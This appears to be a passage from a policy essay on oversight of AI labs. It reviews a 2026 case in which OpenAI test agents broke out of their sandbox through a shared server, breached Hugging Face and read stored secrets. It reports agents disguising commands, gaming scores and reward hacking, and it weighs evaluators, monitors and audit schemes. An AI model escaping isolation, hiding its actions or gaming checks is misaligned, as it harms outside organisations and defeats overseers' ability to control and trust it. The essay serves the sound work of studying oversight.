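In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives the time of many events to the minute, including some of the alerts its staff received. Readers can therefore review the case much as an examining board reviews its notes on a drill, asking who noticed what and what they did next.

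The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Their tasks came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure everything the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with more safeguards.

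OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents could fetch software from an internal server that many tests shared, and they used this server to communicate with one another and to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

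### From the first message to the shutdown

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents on the software server. |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team notices an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents taking the ExploitGym test gain administrator control of the server. |
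| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to the test and advise that nobody needs to stop it. |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under heavy use. Responders find the break-in and take the server offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests with a rebuilt server. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by another route. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
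| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model, locks away its weights and stops work on models derived from it. |
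| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had missed. |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days after it began. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible, and told Hugging Face the same day. On 17 July, after the announcement but before learning this, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

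OpenAI found the Hugging Face intruder partly by luck, because the alert on 19 July came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face might have identified the intruder anyway, because its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's software server. OpenAI stopped the agents and identified what they had done 23 days after on-call staff received the first alert on 27 June, and about eight weeks after the internal team saw the first signs in late May.

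On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the later-stage training of models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

### Isolation, monitoring and response

The agents had no direct internet connection, but OpenAI had given many of its research tests the same login for the software server. The agents could use that login to leave one another messages without exploiting any flaw. To reach the internet, they did have to exploit flaws in the server, including some that nobody had reported. An examiner could not have been expected to find those flaws, but he could have asked why tests that OpenAI wanted to keep separate shared a login.

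After the server failed in July, staff rightly preserved the evidence, removed the shared login from new tests and told the server's maker about the flaw within a day. But they left the rebuilt server within the agents' reach, and the agents found another way out less than 48 hours after it came online. OpenAI removed the server from the test environment only after learning of the attack on Hugging Face.

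OpenAI was already using software to scan models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but mainly for the agents its staff used for coding rather than in training and tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but the company improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

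The June alert reached the on-call staff, who correctly worked out that agents in the ExploitGym test were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. They still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps the activity looked less alarming because staff expect some hacking in a hacking test. At Davis-Besse, too, staff had an innocent explanation for the acid on the reactor head.

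When the server failed a week later, two groups of staff had already seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI then resumed the tests within two days of discovering that agents had taken control of one of its servers. It does not say who approved the restart or what had to be shown first. Naval Reactors requires its director's agreement before anyone restarts a training reactor that its representative has shut down.

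Staff were slow again on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, and they began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of one of the company's machines. OpenAI has since made a rule for its new monitoring that staff should pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show, within 30 minutes of receiving an alert, that it is false. Under such a rule, staff would have paused the tests about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

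OpenAI missed one version of the model until 29 July, six days after staff had reported everything in that family shut down. This failure is smaller, but it would interest an examiner. Like the contractor's forgotten key, the mistake is easy to make when nobody has a complete list of what is running.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI admits only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

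### What METR examined

METR is a non-profit organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

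METR took no payment for the work, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also discloses that it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices. METR stands by its conclusions, but the disclosure shows how an examiner who depends on an invitation can feel pressure even without being paid.

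METR's investigation was about the agents and left out the earlier episodes in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's internal investigation and planned repairs. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR therefore reports a great deal about how the agents cooperated but very little about why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. Somebody would have had to interview the staff to find that out.

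One of METR's findings matters for anyone who examines staff by reading records. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions by making it appear that they had run a different command. All the cases it saw were small. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but an examiner should ask for logs that the agents could not have changed.

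According to The Decoder, METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's proposed method includes interviews with employees, which would reveal the staff's decisions.

### Other incidents and the delay in telling people

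On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that models in its cybersecurity tests had also got into the real systems of outside organisations. It had set up some tests wrongly, so computers it believed were sealed off could reach the internet. The faulty tests dated back to April. If the first break-in happened that month, the public heard of it 91 to 120 days later.

Before starting the test, somebody could have checked for an internet connection by trying to open an outside web page from one of the test computers. An examiner could ask to see a record of that check, then repeat it on a few computers of his own choosing. Evaluating Claude could not have shown whether the computers were connected, but it would still have been useful, because a model that reliably stopped when it reached a real company's systems would have done much less harm.

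Companies also leave some testing to contractors such as Irregular, which ran tests involving models from Meta and Google. An examiner who visited only the two companies' offices might never meet the people who set up such tests, so an examination of a lab has to include its contractors, as Naval Reactors includes the shipyards in its examinations.

The longest delay with two known dates concerns Australia. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The dates given for a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, are 18 June for the access and 10 September for telling the government, a delay of 84 days, compared with nine for Hugging Face.

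These two dates do not show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the access or slow to report it. The company searched millions of past runs after July, so it may have discovered the June access only then. An examiner could find out with a vertical audit like those in the shipyards, following one incident from the first log entry to the message sent to the victim.

Bonta's allegations come from a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. If the figures are right, the public had been told of at most about a third of the incidents.

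Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. METR's records partly support this, since they include dozens of incidents across all the major companies. But other labs' incidents do not explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June.

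The complaint also alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run reportedly continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. The company had published its 30-minute rule less than four weeks earlier. The rule may not have covered this alert, and the account is only an allegation. If the account is accurate, this is the kind of case an examination of conduct exists to find, in which staff don't follow a sensible company rule. Later that month OpenAI said it would pause other training and tests in which its most capable models use tools.

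### Whether testing the model could have caught it

Outside evaluators usually test a model shortly before its release. After the attack, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that this is too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He said a clever model with bad aims would do harm before release, during training or internal tests.

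The Hugging Face case supports him on timing. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage, so that model would never have had a pre-release test. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model, would probably have looked much safer in such a test than it did in July. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that adding the instructions and software that accompany its public products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

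An evaluator could easily miss the problem after a drop of that size. If a model attacked its surroundings in one run out of 20 under research conditions, an evaluator would need about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If the public version did so in one run out of 2,000, the evaluator would need about 6,000 runs.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published six days before the break-in, gives a different reason not to rely on tests of finished models. A model may be scheming, which means pursuing its own aims while hiding them from its developers. Such a model can pass the final test if it is good at choosing when to act on those aims and nobody can follow its reasoning. Its aims might have been easier to see halfway through training, before it learned to hide them or the developer trained away the visible signs.

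This argument applies less well to the Hugging Face incident. The agents tried to fool the test's automatic scoring, but they wrote about this very explicitly in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A suitable test of the finished research model might have revealed the problem if someone had thought to run one under research conditions.

Apollo wants outsiders to test unfinished versions of a model, inspect the training data and review the developer's decisions. It calls the last of these a process review, for which the developer would record what its staff saw at each turning point in training and how they responded. Such a review comes close to examining conduct, although Apollo is mainly interested in how the decisions affected the model. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it would gain from the practice it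 recommends.

### The model's own tendencies

There is a good case that the model was the main problem. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (the models did not behave as their developers intended) as a failure of security. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, some agents got good scores by copying hidden answers or using parts of the computer OpenAI had not meant them to use. These scores reinforced the behaviour, and OpenAI found that it became more common as training went on.

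On this reading, better staff work on the server would only have delayed the agents, since they got past the repairs made in early July. An examiner who checked logins and alert records but not the model could have approved those repairs and missed the reason they would fail. Apollo recommends evaluating unfinished versions of a model, which might have revealed the tendency weeks earlier.

However, staff choices had helped to produce the tendency. Some training tasks were set up wrongly, so an agent could succeed only by cheating. ExploitGym had a similar weakness. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Staff could have listed them without knowing anything about the agents' reasoning, although they would still have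 had to decide which were impossible and which were only hard.

The model's tendencies explain why the agents kept looking for a way out, but not why they were still running two weeks after staff had seen what they were doing. An examination of conduct probably had a better chance than model evaluation of preventing the July attack, because OpenAI already had the evidence and needed somebody to act on it. Stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the attack even without a full understanding of the model, but OpenAI would have needed model evaluation to know whether it was safe to start again.

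### Whether an annual examination would have come in time

An annual examination could easily have missed all this. The first message on the server and the break-in at Hugging Face were 60 days apart, so a visit on a random day of the year would have had about a one in six chance of falling between them. The examiners would also have had to look at the right server.

Earlier examiners could have found the weaknesses the agents later used, such as the shared login and the gap in monitoring, but they might not have objected to them. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and examiners who applied the company's own standards would probably have accepted them. Examiners from other labs might have accepted them too, since their own companies were having similar incidents.

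The staff's readiness to stop a test is easier to examine, because examiners can check it at any time of year without knowing which flaw the agents will find next. They could ask who has the authority to stop a test at night, then read the last 20 serious alerts to see how often anyone used that authority. They could also stage an alert and time the response.

Even so, examiners who found everyone ready in March would have learned little about a decision made on a Saturday in late June. Someone on site all year, such as a Naval Reactors field representative or one of the embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit, would have had a better chance of questioning the decision, if the on-call staff had told them about the alert.

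## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Months before OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, METR piloted an examination of four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The pilot focused on the danger of what METR calls a rogue deployment, in which a group of AI agents runs inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR assessed each company rather than a particular model, and it designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a release was imminent. Both features made the pilot closer to a naval examination than most earlier outside testing of AI.

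Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and the model's raw written reasoning. It also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was improving. METR combined this with its own tests, published documents and a separate red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic (deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave). METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time but could not have made them very robust.

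METR's summary of the pilot does not list interviews among its sources, though some of the information may have come from conversations with company staff. It also does not describe METR choosing whom to question, putting the same problem to several people, or watching anyone respond to an alert, all of which a naval board would do.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which no company could veto. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR judged what was important, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

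Unlike a submarine captain, who cannot withdraw from an examination, the companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the disclosure of their information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The option probably influenced the four that stayed as well, because METR knew that a company unhappy with its private report could leave.

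METR is unusually open about how depending on goodwill affected its work. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. INPO, by contrast, shows chief executives one another's grades, and much of its power comes from the embarrassment this causes. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

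### From the September pledges to signed agreements

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that all leading AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that a company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behaved as intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access that day. His promise went well beyond OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which had defined third-party assessments as evaluations of models ten months earlier.

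Six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity in this area. Accenture describes the same money more broadly as an investment in AI safety, which could include much more than evaluators.

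According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by 15 October the company had also begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and had started talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. OpenAI calls these evaluators "assessors".

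| Company and evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Faculty | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Comparable to an employee's | Details still unsettled in September |
| Anthropic: METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | "Employee-like" | METR publishes its results |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, unfinished versions, training data, records of staff interventions, approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
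| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire's researchers analyse models with their own software | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Unfinished versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Subject to redaction |
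| OpenAI: Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Those tests | Subject to redaction |

Apollo's work at OpenAI will last four months. Press accounts do not report how long the other agreements last or what, if anything, OpenAI pays its assessors. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and discussed an arrangement in which METR would use its own money, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. METR has also reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for a second assessment, which would cover the software that monitors the company's agents.

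### How much the agreements cover conduct

Anthropic says embedded evaluators can follow the decisions behind a model, speak directly to employees and assess how the company operates, which could easily include operational conduct. But the tasks it lists for Faculty all concern models and their safeguards, and access to staff is useful for examining conduct only if someone is assigned to examine it.

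OpenAI's agreements cover training runs fairly well. Apollo will see records of when staff intervened in training, and METR will see what the monitoring software flagged. With both kinds of record, an examiner could check how long staff took to act on a warning and whether they followed the company's rules. Apollo intends to use its records mainly to learn what the training encouraged the model to do. METR can set its own priorities within the run, so it is freer to examine what staff did, although OpenAI has described METR's assessment as one of misaligned behaviour.

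Evaluators pay much less attention to the weights and releases, and none appears to be assigned to check who can copy the weights or who had to approve a release. The contractor with the forgotten key could therefore keep his access even if all six arrangements worked as planned.

This emphasis on models is harder to defend because the methods for testing them are still unsettled. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel calls the situation "a mess" and says evaluations become less accurate as testers move from a single model to whole systems and groups of agents.

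### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for a two-stage test of four claims about subversion, which here means working covertly against the developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

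An assessor who starts from specific claims has to say which ones the evidence supports, and cannot easily fill a report with whatever was convenient to measure. Apollo will publish its methods and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. One report will cover what training rewarded, and the other will cover tests, internal use and detection.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two ways of assessing a developer's claim. An outsider can check whether the developer's assessment was sound, for example by repeating its tests, or investigate the claim by other methods. Apollo should be able to do both, because OpenAI has agreed to provide its own results along with the tools and computing power for new experiments. An outsider who only repeats the developer's tests may repeat its mistakes, as the nuclear industry's shared analysis of boric acid shows.

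The claims also depend on one another. Saying that models have not attempted subversion means little unless somebody would have noticed an attempt. If monitoring had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, two attempts would both go unnoticed a quarter of the time. Apollo therefore needs to know how reliably monitoring detects attempts before it can say much about what has happened during internal use.

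The main drawback of this approach is that assessors test only what a company has claimed. OpenAI could pass on all four claims while its staff routinely ignored alerts about something else. But the method would work very well for examining conduct. A company could claim that no former staff can still copy the weights, and an assessor could disprove this by finding just one of their keys that still works.

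### Who controls the published report

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon called for "editorial independence". In October, however, two unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as the 5th, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

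Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, so part of the disagreement may be about timing.

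Anthropic has some reason to treat newcomers differently, since they are more likely to misunderstand a system or accidentally reveal a secret. But it would need only a right to comment to correct a misunderstanding, and a right to redact to protect a secret. A right to approve the report also lets the company block one that is accurate but embarrassing.

OpenAI's statement was more permissive than some of its earlier terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside the company to test its agent monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Somebody accompanied them on site, and they had to use company devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public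 got only a broad summary. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed the flaws affecting its deployed safeguards, but they had not verified this. At a naval laboratory, the field office would have checked the repair before the contractor could consider the matter finished.

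Access can also be incomplete without anyone intending to hide anything. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was originally supposed to take two days, and they received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had noticed gaps. Examiners less familiar with such data might have accepted the first set.

Apollo's terms let it explain more about what is missing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

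The terms are stricter about what Apollo learns from conversations with employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This rule keeps rumours out of a report and does little harm to a study of models, since Apollo can often run an experiment instead. It would seriously hamper an examination of conduct. An engineer might say that his manager had told him to ignore an alert, with no written record of the conversation. If OpenAI refused to confirm this, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm a statement, but not what the engineer had said.

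METR covers its own costs, but it sometimes lets a company edit what it publishes. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. METR assessed only whether the model could speed up AI research.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture also earns money by helping companies use Anthropic's models. eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) reports that the two firms formed a joint business group in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. They are also developing products for highly regulated industries, according to Anthropic's partnership page. If Faculty finds a serious problem with Claude, its parent company's products may become harder to sell.

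On the day Anthropic announced Faculty's appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. AFP reports that they wanted evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess. They also ruled out payment that depends on the findings, and ownership or governance by a leading AI company. Faculty seems to fail the first condition, although nobody has alleged that its pay depends on what it finds.

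Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. Anthropic says it is paying for the work directly because the matter is urgent, but that in the long term a common pool or governments should fund it. Faculty's head, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust them.

In October Anthropic set a test of independence: an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could reasonably say that it does not depend on Anthropic financially, since its annual revenue is about $70 billion. If Anthropic paid its entire $1 billion to Accenture over five years, the fees would be roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue over that period. They would matter far more to Faculty, whose managers will decide how to word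 the findings.

The objection is worth taking seriously because, in the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. Accenture also has a reputation to lose, and it plans to evaluate other AI developers. Some of them might avoid an evaluator known for being soft, while others might prefer one. Until a body other than Anthropic chooses the evaluator, the public has little way of knowing whether a reputation for rigor or for leniency brings an evaluator more business.

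David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. The naval boards also draw their members from the community they examine, but Naval Reactors decides who sits on them.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman promised access like an employee's, but OpenAI's first agreements fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors appeared to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

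Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unapproved employee with a complaint about her manager would therefore have to identify herself to OpenAI before she could explain the complaint to Apollo.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to additional employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with the assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

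Mowshowitz thinks the programme is worthwhile and the assessors well chosen, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its obligations under the White House accord, the voluntary agreement AI executives signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from the pledge, but hopes the pilot will lead to something better. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

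He is right about the present terms. It is less clear that OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, since it describes these agreements as a first phase. One could also object that few employees have unlimited access, so a literal promise of employee-like access was never a promise to show outsiders everything. But ordinary employees can usually talk to a colleague without asking permission, and this is the kind of access that an examination of conduct needs most. (An evaluator would also need something most employees lack, which is the freedom to publish what they learn.)

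### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the case. The third, Jasmine Wang, had supported calls for slower AI development.

Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said OpenAI explained his dismissal only verbally, telling him it was about how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings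 that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI says it dismissed all three for violating clear policies on sensitive information, and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in a public letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the employees had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

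Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. An employee can raise good safety concerns and also mishandle confidential information, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This practice is normal, but it leaves other staff guessing about what the three did wrong.

Their uncertainty is a problem for evaluators whichever account is true. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the letter in which the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its list of approved contacts, announced about six weeks later, gives some staff a clear answer. An engineer on the list knows she may talk to Apollo, but a colleague who isn't on it knows the company will hear about it if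 he tries, and after October that would probably be enough to keep him quiet.

Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. OpenAI's public statements do not address this detail. If she is right, OpenAI left sensitive access in place after it was no longer needed, much like the contractor's key. An examiner could check such a claim by looking at her request to the IT department and the current list of people who can open the inbox, without deciding whether OpenAI was right to dismiss her.

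### A resident evaluator and a visiting board

Evaluators who stay at a company for months can see how it operates when nobody is preparing for a visit. They may notice that a one-time exception has become the usual practice, or that people stop raising objections when a release is late. They also have time to learn the company's systems, which may be the hardest part of the job for a short-term visitor.

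An evaluator who works inside a company may grow too close to the people they are judging, as Rickover feared his field staff would, or may hope to work for them later. Rickover's field staff reported to a headquarters that the contractors did not control, but AI evaluators have no equivalent. If METR or Apollo falls out with a company, it may lose its access and be unable to do some of the work it exists to do.

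Members of a visiting board can be blunter because they remain strangers and soon leave. They have also seen other organisations, so they can recognise when something all of a company's staff consider normal is unusual. METR could do some of this because it is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October the companies discussed a rule against working at two labs at once, which would make such comparisons harder if they applied it to whole organisations and not just to individuals. Their worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but a company could address it by keeping separate teams and letting them compare how staff handle alerts without sharing how each model was trained.

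Apollo's arrangement is somewhere between the two. Its team has plenty of time. Six people working for four months is about twice the effort of a full INPO review, assuming that review takes 25 people two weeks at the plant. But the team will leave before it can watch a full year of releases, and may miss much of the daily conversation while it is there. The researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August had an escort, which can make what visitors see much less typical of an ordinary day.

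The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse showed that being on site is not enough. The Navy uses both field staff and visiting examiners, and AI companies could sensibly do the same. The visitors could begin by asking the resident which alerts from the past year had worried him, then ask the staff about any serious ones he had not mentioned.

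## What audit proposals, the White House accord and state laws would inspect

The evaluators embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic are there because the companies invited them. Researchers, legislators and the White House have since proposed or adopted schemes that would make outside scrutiny a regular duty, or at least a public promise. These schemes differ widely in what an auditor would do. Some would require only model tests and a review of written policies, while a few would also have the auditor ask on-call staff what they did about the last alert.

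The most detailed proposal, from Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors in January 2026, defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. Including practices means the audit covers how the company operates, since a company could truthfully claim to have a release policy while its managers approve half the releases without following it.

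Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's internal use of unreleased models, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. An auditor who looked only at public products would have missed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake portfolio blindness. A developer usually has many models at once, including unfinished versions and versions made for particular customers, and the auditor may see only the one that behaves best.

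### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how far a reader can rely on the audit's conclusion. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and time and takes less on trust.

An AAL-1 audit, which offers limited assurance, lasts from a few weeks to a few months and concentrates on one system. The auditor tests several versions of the model, reads documents the company provides and interviews key staff about who reports to whom, relying heavily on the company's own statements. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit at this level cannot detect "gaps between documentation and actual practice", which are what an examination of conduct looks for.

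At AAL-2 the auditor stays for months and bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She repeats some of the company's model tests and reads release checklists, records of past incidents and logs of when staff escalated problems to their superiors. She also interviews people in safety, security, policy and product teams to learn how they make decisions in practice. One sample conclusion about conduct is that staff followed the company's release procedure for a particular model. The list of teams leaves out the engineers who run training and keep the test computers working, though an auditor could presumably ask to see them.

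An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her and that the areas she samples are typical of the rest. These assumptions save a great deal of time, but they leave the audit poorly protected against falsified records. An auditor who relied on them would probably have accepted the falsified water test records aboard USS Hampton.

AAL-3 is a multi-year commitment. The lead auditor may examine any system, process or decision, interview all relevant staff and read internal messages about safety. She reviews major decisions as the company makes them, including exceptions to safety rules. An auditor with these powers at OpenAI in early July could have asked why staff were restarting the cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Someone other than the company must fund an AAL-3 audit.

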